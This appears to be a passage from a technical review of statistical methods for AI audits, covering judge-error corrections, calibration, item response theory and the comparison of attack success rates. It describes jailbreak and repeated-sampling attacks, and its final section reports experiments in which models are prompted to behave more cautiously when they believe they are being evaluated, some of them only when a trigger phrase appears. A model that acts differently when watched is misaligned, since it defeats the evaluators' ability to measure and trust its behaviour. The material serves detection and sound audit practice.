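A poor judge does little harm to the PPI++ estimate, because λ approaches zero as J does and the estimate relies increasingly on the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, so its estimate becomes very unstable when the judge is poor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* also found PPI++ more precise than Rogan–Gladen for yes-or-no verdicts, especially with weak judges.

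Prediction-powered inference needs labelled cases in which the behaviour is about as common as it is in the audit. The regulator's original calibration set doesn't meet this requirement, because staff assembled it to be 25% harmful. The judge flagged 63 of those 400 cases, or 15.75%, which is 9.25 points below the human rate. The original method would add this shortfall to the audit's reading of 2.2% and report 11.5%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator can use the same set because it takes only sensitivity and specificity from it. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations that held the true rate at 50% in the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration data. Prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two rates differed, but the Rogan–Gladen estimator was not.

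The correction is robust only to changes in how common the behaviour is. If the judge is worse at long replies and the audit contains more of them, its sensitivity in the audit will differ from the calibrated value and the correction will be wrong. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long replies, correcting within each group, then combining the results. An auditor who can have people label some of the target system's own outputs will usually do better with PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen estimator is for auditors who want to reuse an existing set of labels, or who had to search for positive cases because a random sample would contain almost none.

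### When the judge's errors differ between systems

Reusing labels is most tempting, and most dangerous, when comparing systems. Suppose chatbots A and B both give harmful replies in 20% of tests, and the judge never raises a false alarm. It catches 90% of A's harmful replies but only 70% of B's, perhaps because B words them more politely. The measured rates are then 18% for A and 14% for B. With 1,000 tests each, the 95% margin on the difference is 3.2 points, so A looks significantly worse than B even though their true rates are equal.

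Correcting both readings with A's sensitivity makes this slightly worse, giving 20% and 15.6%. When both readings share a calibration, the false alarm term cancels in the subtraction, so the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. Since J is at most 1, the correction can enlarge a difference but never change its sign.

When the behaviour is rare, a difference in the judge's specificity between two chatbots distorts the comparison more than a difference in its sensitivity. If chatbots A and B both misbehave in 1% of tests and the judge catches 80% of cases in each, a specificity of 0.99 for A and 0.97 for B gives measured rates of 1.8% and 3.8%.

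Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested how often this happens and how serious the effects are. He compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, which has an answer key that provides the true labels. Two larger models read each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and judged whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for the comparison. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

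| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels used for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels, twice as many | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as the shared version | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

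In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw verdicts put it well behind Qwen. The shared correction put it further behind, with an interval far from the true difference. The judge marked 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct, but only 75% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, so it was barely better than chance on Gemma's. Calibrating the judge separately for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead, with both judges and also with twice the labels. All four estimates come from one random split of the questions, so they are not independent.

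The maths result is arguably the more worrying one, because the calibration data gave no clear warning. Fiedler proposes checking J for each system and the difference in J between them. In maths the interval for that difference ran from −0.25 to +0.02, so it included zero, and the shared correction still reported a confident lead for Qwen where the models were practically tied. He derives the error that shared calibration introduces into a system's corrected rate:

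error = [ true rate × (gap in sensitivity) − (1 − true rate) × (gap in specificity) ] / J

Each gap is the value for the system being corrected minus the value for the system that supplied the labels, and J is the value for the system that supplied the labels. In maths both gaps were −6 points, and the formula gives an error of −5.4 points for Gemma, which accounts for most of the 7.3 points by which the estimate was off. An interval that includes zero is therefore necessary for sharing labels but not sufficient, particularly when the systems are close.

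Raw comparisons can also be right by luck. In engineering, with Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 3 ahead by 1.2 points, which was its true lead. The raw lead was correct because the judge happened to underestimate both models' accuracy by the same amount.

Fiedler's simulations support this. He held J at 0.3 for one model and made the judge increasingly accurate on the other. By the time the gap in J reached 0.3, the shared correction was further from the truth than the uncorrected verdicts. His evidence shows that such gaps can be large enough to reverse a finding, but it comes from two small models and yes-or-no grading of exam answers, so it doesn't show how large the gaps are for safety behaviours.

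Calibrating the judge on each system's own outputs removes the spurious difference between A and B by correcting both rates to 20%, but it requires more labels and makes the estimates less precise. With 100 confirmed harmful replies from each chatbot and 1,000 tests each, the corrected difference is zero, plus or minus about 5 points, so the auditor would fail to notice a real difference of 4 points.

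The labels are also expensive to collect. If 2% of a system's replies are harmful, people have to read about 5,000 replies from each system to find 100 harmful ones. Auditors also need labels from every system to check whether several systems can share one calibration set, so sharing saves money only in later audits of the same systems with the same judge. If the judge changes, auditors have to run the new one on the labelled cases and re-estimate its error rates. When Dobi and colleagues tried several language models as labellers for one policy area, the share of violations they caught varied by 18 percentage points.

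### Rare behaviour and silent probes

At a true rate of 0.1%, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false, as the earlier example from Pinterest showed. The relative error in the reading is approximately

false alarm rate / true rate − (1 − sensitivity + false alarm rate)

As the behaviour gets rarer, the percentage by which false positives can raise a reading has no upper limit, whereas missed cases can never lower it by more than 100%. With a sensitivity of 90%, the reading in this example is 0.19%, almost double the true rate.

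In principle, the Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects a measured rate for the probe's errors, but it needs the false alarm rate to a precision that few auditors can achieve. Measuring a false alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 15,000 clean cases. Even then, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.16%, before counting any sampling error in the measured rate.

For this reason Dobi and colleagues normally publish the uncorrected rate and monitor the labeller's errors. They apply the correction when the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the reading, or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change they want to detect. The regulator's judge is far past the first threshold, since its false alarm rate of 1% is nearly half its reading of 2.2%. Dobi and colleagues also estimate error rates on a random subsample of the items they are measuring,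 because a labeller may do worse on the content that most people see, and a validation set chosen for convenience would not reveal this.

When an unexpected rise sets off an alert at Pinterest, the team runs the labeller again on the same items and has experts check the flags that most influence the result. An auditor with few flags can have experts check all of them. The regulator would have 22 replies to check, of which about 12 would be harmful. Removing the false alarms leaves 1.2%, and dividing that by the sensitivity of 0.6 gives a corrected share of 2.0%, as before. The margin falls from 2.4 points to about 1.2, because the calculation no longer depends on the uncertain specificity. When behaviour is rare, checking every flag is probably the best use of a small labelling budget, though the auditor still needs positive controls to measure sensitivity.

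Checking flags doesn't help when the probe raises none. If the measured rate is zero, the numerator of the formula is specificity − 1, so the corrected rate is zero or negative regardless of the system's true rate. *Catching One in Five*, the study of an agent that takes food and drink orders, reports that the automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which a human analyst confirmed 23 distinct defects.

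The reason for the silence matters. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule, and nothing connected it to the language model judge's scores. Its sensitivity to other defects was therefore zero by design. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with order confirmation or the contents of the cart, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice", because its form had no suitable category. None affected the gate. No statistical correction could have recovered these defects from the gate's output, but reading the judge's notes would have turned up many of them. (If a probe's sensitivity is known and above zero, a silent run does put an upper limit on the true rate.)

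If the gate flags 10% of conversations, *Catching One in Five* estimates that the true rate could be anywhere between 29% and 56%. It rightly presents this range as a rough illustration. Nobody had measured the gate's specificity, and the formula requires the sensitivity and the flagged rate to count the same thing. Here, the sensitivity of about 20% is the share of recurring *types* of defect that the gate caught, whereas the flagged rate is a share of conversations.

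Every correction also depends on the accuracy of the human labels. The count of 23 defects comes from one analyst's review. When two annotators independently labelled 80 conversations for the same study, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and most of their disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. The Rogan–Gladen estimator and prediction-powered inference both assume the human labels are correct, so if reviewers overlook a type of harm, the corrected rate leaves it out too.

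### AuAu, a benchmark that corrects its readings

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) audits authoritarian attitudes in 17 language models and applies the Rogan–Gladen formula under the name "adjusted count". In one part of the audit, models respond in their own words to statements from psychological questionnaires. Three judge models, chosen from different cultural backgrounds, read each response, and the response counts as authoritarian only if all three judge it authoritarian. This strict rule keeps the false alarm rate at 3% but lowers the sensitivity to 38%, measured on 200 responses labelled by people. J is therefore 0.35, and the correction multiplies every difference between models by almost three.

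To compute intervals, Einwiller and colleagues resample the labelled responses together with the models' answers, so the intervals include the uncertainty in the judges' error rates. The resulting intervals are very wide. The corrected rate is 16.7% for DeepSeek V3.2, with an interval from 7% to 36%, and 52.4% for Grok 4.1 Fast, with an interval from 34% to 100%. Ordinary intervals around the raw readings would have been much narrower but centred on the wrong values.

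Authoritarian responses are much rarer in another part of the benchmark, where the models carry out realistic writing tasks, with corrected rates of at most 7.7%. Most of the judges tried raised too many false alarms for rates this low, so the researchers trained one to raise very few.

The study reports a single pair of error rates for the questionnaire responses from all 17 models, so the calibration is shared. The highest corrected rate, 79.0% for the Russian model GigaChat, is 4.7 times DeepSeek's. Judge error alone could explain that gap only if the judges' J were 4.7 times as high on GigaChat's responses as on DeepSeek's, slightly more than the fourfold gap that Fiedler found in biology. The gap between Grok 4.1 Fast (52.4%) and Gemini 3 Flash (31.0%) would require a ratio of only 1.7.

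## Comparing behaviour through a coarse probe

The corrections described so far estimate a true rate from a reading. They assume that the probe has one sensitivity and one specificity for everything in the reading, or for everything in each group that the auditor corrects separately. But many audits publish a single number that covers very different failures, some easy to catch and some hard. A *coarse probe* merges different behaviours, or responds to some more than to others, so many combinations of true rates can give the same reading.

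The auditor can still calculate in the other direction, from a specific claim about a system's behaviour to the reading it implies. This requires knowing how the probe responds to each part of that behaviour. *Forward comparison* means calculating the implied reading and comparing it with the observed one. The claim can come from a developer, a legal threshold, or a more detailed study of a second system.

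An auditor can check a claim about a system's behaviour by predicting the probe's reading from the claimed rates, or by estimating the true rates from the reading. With one behaviour and known error rates, both methods give the same verdict. When a reading merges several behaviours, the claim still implies exactly one expected reading, but more than one set of true rates could produce the same reading.

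### How atmospheric scientists compare instruments

Forward comparison is best developed in atmospheric science. A satellite instrument measures radiation, and software uses the measurements to estimate the amount of a gas, such as ozone, at each altitude. The instrument is more sensitive to some altitudes than to others, so the software fills the gaps from a *prior profile*, a best guess made beforehand. The published estimate therefore blends the real atmosphere with the guess.

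Rodgers and Connor (2003), in *Intercomparison of remote sounding instruments*, set out how to compare such an estimate with a much more detailed profile, from a computer model or a finer instrument. They first convert the detailed profile into what the satellite would report:

expected report = a + A(x − a)

- x is the detailed profile, a list of amounts at successive altitudes.
- a is the prior profile, a list of the same length.
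- A is the *averaging kernel*, a table with one row for each altitude in the report. The numbers in a row give how strongly the reported amount at that altitude responds to the true amount at every altitude.

The formula starts from the guess and adds the part of the difference x − a that the instrument can detect. The instrument is sensitive to the gas where the numbers in a row add up to about 1. Where they add up to nearly 0, the reported value is just the guess, whatever the atmosphere contains.

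Suppose the guess is 50 parts per billion of ozone at every altitude, a model predicts 80 at every altitude, and the numbers in one row add up to 0.3. The satellite reading should then be 50 + 0.3 × (80 − 50) = 59. A reading of 60 agrees well with the model, although comparing it directly with 80 would suggest that the model is 20 parts per billion too high.

The measurement equation for an audit has the same form. Rodgers and Connor describe the prior as a profile that measurement would leave unchanged if there were no signal error. For a probe with a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.99, the corresponding value is a true rate of about 1.4%, where misses and false alarms cancel. The expected reading is 1.4% + 0.29 × (true rate − 1.4%). The factor of 0.29 is Youden's J, which takes the place of the averaging kernel.

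In *A retrieval strategy for interactive ensemble data assimilation*, Hoffman (2018) subtracts the guess's contribution from the satellite's report and compares the remainder with A times the modelled profile, so that both sides have "the same degree of smoothing". An auditor can similarly subtract the false alarm rate from the reading and compare the remainder with the claimed rate multiplied by J.

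Two instruments with different averaging kernels will disagree even if both work perfectly. After adjusting both to the same prior, Rodgers and Connor write the difference between their reports as (A₁ − A₂)(x − a) plus measurement errors. They calculated the size of this difference for a ground-based instrument and a satellite instrument that both measure carbon monoxide. In a direct comparison, the expected disagreement was about half as large as the natural variation in the atmosphere. When they instead used the ground-based result to simulate the satellite's report, the expected disagreement fell to about 20% of that variation.

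Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2010), in *Intercomparison methods for satellite measurements of atmospheric composition*, applied the idea to a year of ozone data from two instruments on one satellite. They passed the same simulated atmosphere through each instrument's averaging kernel. The two results differed in much the same way as the real measurements, so most of the observed disagreement came from the instruments' different sensitivities. The remaining differences were generally below 10 parts per billion.

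They also tested the shortcut of passing one instrument's finished report through the other's kernel. At 180 places and times with balloon measurements to check against, the differences from the simulated atmosphere correlated at about 0.9 with the true differences between the instruments. The shortcut's correlation was only 0.70 at one altitude and 0.52 at a lower one, and it underestimated the differences. The second kernel shrinks the first instrument's errors along with everything else. An auditor has the same problem when they treat another audit's reading as the true rate and convert it using their own probe's sensitivity. If that reading is 2 points too high and the sensitivity is 0.1, the error shrinks to 0.2 points and is easy to miss.

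### A claim about three types of request

In a hypothetical audit, the developer of a health chatbot states how often the chatbot gives unsafe advice for three equally common types of request. The auditor's probe raises no false alarms, but its sensitivity differs by type. For example, it easily detects a wrong dose but often misses harm in a long conversation because the harm appears only after the test has ended.

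| Type of request | Claimed failure rate | Sensitivity | Expected reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine doses | 1% | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| Symptoms | 2% | 0.5 | 1.0% |
| Long conversations about distress | 10% | 0.1 | 1.0% |
| All three | 4.3% | | 0.97% |

The audit finds a failure rate of 1.0%, which is almost exactly what the developer's claimed average of 4.3% implies for this probe. Comparing the two figures directly would wrongly make the chatbot look more than four times as safe as the developer said.

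Dividing the reading by an average sensitivity would not fix this. The three sensitivities average 0.5, which gives a corrected rate of 2.0%, less than half the claimed 4.3%. As with harmful replies of different severity, the overall sensitivity depends on the mix of failures. It is 0.97/4.3, or about 22%, under the developer's claimed mix, but the auditor can't assume that mix because checking it is part of the audit.

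A reading that matches the claim is weak evidence for it. If the chatbot failed in 20% of long conversations, the true average would be 7.7%, but the expected reading would rise only to 1.3%. With 3,000 tests, the 95% margin around the observed 1.0% is about 0.36 points, so the result is consistent with both the claim and a chatbot that fails in long conversations twice as often as claimed.

Even without sampling error, a reading of 1.0% is compatible with any true average from 1.1%, if all the failures concern doses, to 10%, if they all occur in long conversations. If the probe's sensitivity to one type of failure were zero, the reading would put no limit on failures of that type. A reading that disagrees with the developer's claim can be more informative. For example, a reading of 3% would be three times what the claim implies, so either the developer understated the failures or the auditor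 underestimated the probe's sensitivity.

The auditor can learn more from the same tests by reporting each type separately. With 1,000 tests of each type, doubling the failure rate in long conversations raises the expected number of flags for that type from 10 to 20. The same 10 extra flags raise the combined total from 29 to 39, an increase that is harder to distinguish from chance.

### When the sensitivities are uncertain

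The auditor has only rough estimates of the three sensitivities. Comparing 1.0% directly with 4.3% doesn't avoid this problem, because it assumes that all three equal 1, which is much further from the calibration results than any reasonable estimate. The auditor can instead recalculate the expected reading over the whole range of each sensitivity that the calibration data allow. In the example, suppose those ranges are as follows.

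| Sensitivity varied | Range | Expected reading under the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine doses only | 0.80–0.95 | 0.93–0.98% |
| Symptoms only | 0.30–0.70 | 0.83–1.10% |
| Long conversations only | 0.02–0.30 | 0.70–1.63% |
| All three together | as above | 0.53–1.78% |

The observed 1.0% is still consistent with the claim, and comparing it directly with 4.3% is still wrong across the whole range. The recalculation also shows that nearly all the uncertainty comes from long conversations, so the next calibration labels would be most useful there. More dose questions with known answers would hardly help.

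The test is now weaker, though, because a failure rate of 20% in long conversations, instead of 10%, gives an expected reading between 0.6% and 2.8%, which overlaps most of the range under the claim. False alarms also affect the expected reading. If the probe wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies of every type, the expected reading under the claim would be 1.9% with the original sensitivities, and the observed 1.0% would be too low. The auditor should therefore set all these ranges before looking at the reading, since afterwards they could easily choose values that make a claim pass or fail.

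Atmospheric scientists have a more complete treatment. In *WOMBAT*, Zammit-Mangion, Bertolacci and colleagues (2021) use satellite data to estimate where carbon dioxide enters and leaves the atmosphere. They treat measurement biases as unknowns with probability distributions and carry that uncertainty through to the final estimates. On one satellite dataset, they could attribute about 80% of the measurement-error variance to errors that were correlated across measurements. Similarly, an error in a probe's estimated sensitivity shifts the expected result of every test of that type in the same direction, so running more tests does not average it out.

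### When two attack success rates can be compared

None of the AI audits discussed here converts a developer's claim into an expected reading before making a comparison. The closest work is on *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Its usual result is an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful goals that the testers got the system to help with. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions that together are enough to make such rates comparable:

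- *Conceptual coherence*: the underlying quantities that the two rates estimate are ones that it makes sense to compare.
- *Measurement validity*: each rate is a valid measurement of its own quantity.

They illustrate a failure of the first condition with an earlier study of *jailbreaks*, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. That study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival method on the same model. But it collected 392 replies to each harmful request with its own method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge, while it collected only one reply per request with the rival method. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time.

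The success rate over many attempts depends on how the one-attempt rate varies across requests, as well as on its average. Suppose 100 requests succeed 20% of the time on average. If each has a 20% chance on each attempt, nearly all of them will succeed at least once in 49 attempts. If 20 always succeed and the other 80 never do, the rate will stay at 20% however many attempts the tester makes.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder form of this when they repeated part of the earlier experiment. They varied the randomness of the model's word choice and took 49 replies to each request at each setting. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The apparent increase in vulnerability therefore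 depended on the number of attempts. They add that researchers often cannot correct such comparisons afterwards without logs of the individual attempts.

Repeating a harmful request can seem to work almost as well as using a jailbreak. The researchers sent harmful requests 50 times each, without a jailbreak, to a model that an earlier comparison had ranked among the safest, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in that comparison had reached 88% with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap is approximate.

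A measurement can be invalid because of the requests or the judge. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one of the ten requests in its political category clearly violated the policy the set was meant to test. A system that answers such questions gets a high attack success rate without doing anything wrong.

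A judge's errors can also differ between systems, as in Fiedler's comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues use the measurement equation to show that this can distort a comparison even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on each system and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The expected readings are still 46% and 60%, because the judge misses successful attacks more often on the first system and raises false alarms more often on the second. Error rates can also differ between attack methods, so the researchers recommend reporting them separately for each method where relevant. Their example starts from known true rates, but an auditor could use the same equation to test a developer's claim by putting the claimed rate in place of the true one.

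### How the detail of scoring changes a comparison

A probe can also be coarse because its scoring treats different outputs as the same. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can pick the intended meaning of a word in a sentence. The options came from WordNet, a dictionary database that draws very fine distinctions between meanings. Three professional lexicographers labelled the hardest cases. The researchers scored the models' answers twice, once with WordNet's fine senses and once after merging similar senses into broader ones.

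The table covers 307 hard cases. Agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| | Fine senses | Coarse senses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among lexicographers | 0.600 | 0.805 |
| Agreement between models and lexicographers | 0.551 | 0.812 |
| Average accuracy of three leading models | 66% | 87% |

With fine senses, the models agreed with the lexicographers significantly less than the lexicographers agreed with each other. With coarse senses, there was no significant difference, so "models match experts" is a fair summary of only the coarse result.

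Merging senses can remove two kinds of disagreement. In a sentence about a court ruling, the lexicographers split over whether "evidence" had its legal or its everyday sense. The merged sense covers both and loses little of practical importance. For "negotiation" in "negotiation text", all three lexicographers chose the activity of negotiating, while all three models chose a discussion aimed at agreement. Coarse scoring counts the models as correct even though they differed from a unanimous panel.

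Part of the improvement in accuracy is automatic, since a correct fine-grained answer is still correct after senses are merged. Philippov and colleagues measured this part by merging senses at random 1,000 times, keeping the number and sizes of the groups the same. Random merging raised the models' accuracy by 9 to 10 points, compared with 19 to 22 for the real grouping, so nearly half of the gain comes from having fewer options to confuse. The models also did not differ significantly from the experts under three public groupings that the researchers had not designed. This does not prove that they are equal, because under one of those groupings the data were still consistent with the models being as much as 0.10 below the experts.

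The same problem affects tests of AI agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sets agents 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, and tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the benchmark, defines *partial credit* as the average task score, where each task is scored from 0 to 1, and *full completion* as the share of tasks that score exactly 1. Full completion is the coarser measure because an agent that misses one checkpoint gets the same result as one that does nothing.

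The first three rows below come from *OSWorld 2.0*, and the last comes from *Qwen-CUA* (2026).

| Agent | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% |

Claude Opus 4.7 is 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on full completion and very slightly behind it on partial credit. Qwen-CUA-Max and Claude Opus 4.8 also rank in opposite orders on the two measures, although their full-completion scores differ by less than one task in 108. Comparing one agent's partial credit with another's full completion would show a gap of 30 points or more between agents that are about equally good.

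No formula converts one of these averages into the other. An agent that finishes half the tasks and gets nowhere on the rest scores 50% on both, while one that gets halfway through every task scores 50% with partial credit and 0% without it. An auditor who has the individual task scores can calculate both averages and use whichever one the other study reported. The averages must also cover the same tasks to be comparable. *RSIAgent* reports results for an 82-task subset and counts one task as zero because its setup failed.

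OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The model is 18 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8's result in the table if this score measures partial credit, and 52 points ahead if it measures full completion. The choice of score would matter just as much for a regulation that applied to agents scoring above 50%, because Claude Opus 4.8 would be covered under partial credit but far below the threshold under full completion.

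## The range over which a test can tell systems apart

Different systems can get the same score because the scoring is coarse, as with full completion on OSWorld 2.0, or because the test's questions, or *items*, are much too easy or too hard for them. If an auditor sends two chatbots 100 blunt requests for dangerous advice, both may refuse nearly all of them, even if one would comply much sooner under pressure. This is a *ceiling effect*, while a *floor effect* occurs when the attacks are so strong that almost every system fails.

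*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from capability testing. Claude Opus and Qwen Plus scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but the gap between them was over 20% on the harder SuperGPQA. SuperGPQA also covers many more subjects, so difficulty may not explain the whole increase.

### A measurement model for items and systems

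*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, describes how the chance of passing an item depends on both the item and the system. Its two-parameter form is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- P is the chance that the system passes the item.
- θ is the system's *level* on whatever the test measures. If refusing a harmful request counts as a pass, a higher level means a more cautious system.
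- b is the item's *difficulty*, the level at which a system has an even chance of passing.
- a is the item's *discrimination*, which sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. (It describes one item, whereas d′ described a judge.)

Levels and difficulties are on the same scale, in units called logits. Take two systems one logit apart and an item with a = 1.5 whose difficulty lies halfway between them. The higher system passes it 68% of the time and the lower one 32%, a gap of 36 points. If the item is so easy that the lower system passes it 98% of the time, the higher one passes it 99.5%, a gap of 1.5 points.

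An item's *information* measures how much one answer narrows down the system's level. It is the squared slope of the curve, [aP(1 − P)]², divided by the variance of a single answer, P(1 − P), which gives

information = a²P(1 − P)

The test's total information is the sum of the information from each item, and the standard error of the estimated level is 1 divided by the square root of that total. The results for 100 items with a = 1.5 are below.

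| Share of items passed | Total information | Standard error of the level | Items needed for a standard error of 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56.3 | 0.13 | 100 |
| 80% | 36.0 | 0.17 | 156 |
| 90% | 20.3 | 0.22 | 278 |
| 98% | 4.4 | 0.48 | 1,276 |

The usual margin of error on a score does not show this loss. A score near the ceiling hardly moves when the system's level changes, so it measures that level less precisely than a score near 50% does, even though its margin of error is smaller. With 100 items, the 95% margin is about 10 points around a score of 50% and less than 3 points around 98%.

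Judge errors flatten the curve further. The regulator's judge misses 40% of harmful replies, so the recorded pass rate cannot fall below 40% even for a system that always gives harmful advice. These misses raise the standard errors from 0.13 and 0.48 to about 0.21 and 0.84.

An auditor has to estimate a and b from the answers of many systems before using them on a new system. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) estimated them using up to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. Within each benchmark, discrimination varied about tenfold between items. Since information depends on the square of discrimination, one item can provide as much information as about a hundred others that systems pass equally often.

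The best items also depend on the auditor's question. An auditor deciding whether a system meets a fixed threshold needs items that are informative at that threshold, while one tracking small changes in a single system needs items near that system's current level.

### Choosing items as the test proceeds

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) choose different items for each system. They estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 models on a public leaderboard. To test a new model, their program picks the item that is most informative at the model's current estimated level, updates the estimate from the answer, and repeats until it has used a set number of items. A correct answer usually leads to a harder item.

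The evaluation covered six models, each saved at 61 to 94 points during training, and six benchmarks that mostly test knowledge and reasoning. The table compares the method with random items scored in two ways. "Rank error" is how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another that tests the same ability. "Fluctuation" is the score's total movement between training steps, relative to its overall change. "Steadiness" is the rank correlation between the score and the amount of training.

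| Measure | Items | Random items, share correct | Random items, estimated level | Chosen items, estimated level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error (lower is better) | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation (lower is better) | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Steadiness (higher is better) | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

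With 500 items the advantage in rank error almost disappears, but choosing the items still halves the fluctuation. Some of the benefit comes from avoiding mislabelled items, which the program rarely picks because they tend to discriminate poorly. A random set of 100 items from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 in a chosen set.

The gain is smaller for safety tests and fades sooner as items are added. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a model's full score on three refusal benchmarks with 18–34% less error from ten chosen items than from ten random ones. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. They aimed to reproduce the full benchmark's score, so if nearly every system passes the full benchmark, nearly every system would pass the short version too.

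Choosing items can't remove a ceiling in the item pool either. Hofmann and colleagues point out that their fitted scale gives practically the same maximum difficulty to every item that none of their 102 models solved. A much stronger model would soon reach those items, and the scale would not show which were harder. They recommend updating the scale regularly with results from newer models.

### Building new items at a system's level

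In Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, Wang and colleagues write new items when the existing ones run out. The method tests whether a system refuses harmful requests, answers harmless requests that look harmful, follows detailed instructions, and sticks to a correct answer under pressure. They build each item from a plain request and up to three "skills" that make it harder, such as role-play or a length limit.

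To set the scale, they ran 500 random combinations per category on nine reference models, 40 times each. They kept the items that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 183 to 416 per category. They then estimated difficulties with the one-parameter (*Rasch*) model, which gives every item the same discrimination.

A new system first answers chosen items from this bank. If its estimated level falls clearly outside the range of the nine reference models, a search program tests it on new combinations of skills, adding skills when the system passes too easily and removing them when it fails. The program keeps items that the system passes about half the time. The reference models then answer those items too, because the new system's answers alone don't show whether an item is hard or the system's level is low.

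When the researchers ran the search on the reference models themselves, most of the items it found were near the right difficulty. The fitted scale predicted average pass rates between 35% and 83%, mostly close to 50%, and stronger models received harder items. This shows the search works, but not how much better the method separates systems than a fixed test of the same length.

Five models from families outside the reference set were also tested. Of the 20 combinations of model and category, seven were outside the reference range. Falcon-H1R-7B was the most extreme on harmful requests. The short adaptive test put it at 4.91 and the full item bank at 3.60, compared with about 1.05 for the most cautious reference model. Adding 47 new items lowered Falcon's estimates to 3.12 and 3.28.

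New items did not always resolve the disagreement. For phi-4 on the same category, the two estimates were 2.76 and 2.19 before the new items and 2.80 and 2.26 after, although their reported standard errors were below 0.05. Those standard errors are calculated as if the item difficulties were known and every item followed the curve. Running each item 40 times reduces the random error in its pass rate, but not the error that arises when an item is unusually hard for one system, because that affects all 40 runs.

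### Answer patterns that the model does not expect

The fitted curves also predict which items a system should pass. Suppose a system's level gives it a 90% chance on each of two easy items and a 10% chance on each of two hard ones. It will pass the easy pair and fail the hard pair 66% of the time. The reverse pattern gives the same score of two out of four but should occur only once in 10,000 attempts.

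A *person-fit statistic* measures how unlikely a pattern is. The one that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use, l_z, starts from the log-likelihood of the answers, where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

L = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

l_z = (L − expected value of L) / (standard deviation of L)

In the example, the expected pattern has an l_z of 0.7 and the reverse pattern has one of −6.0.

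The researchers used this statistic to look for models that behave differently when tested. A system prompt told each model it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every request ("uniform"), only to the model's weakest category of harm ("targeted"), or only when a trigger phrase appeared ("triggered"). The prompts also came in plain, persona and incentive versions. The test was 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They flagged any run with an l_z below the 10th percentile of 171 ordinary models, which fixes the false alarm rate at 10%.

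| Version of the prompt | Targeted runs flagged | Triggered runs flagged | Uniform runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
| Persona | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Incentive | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

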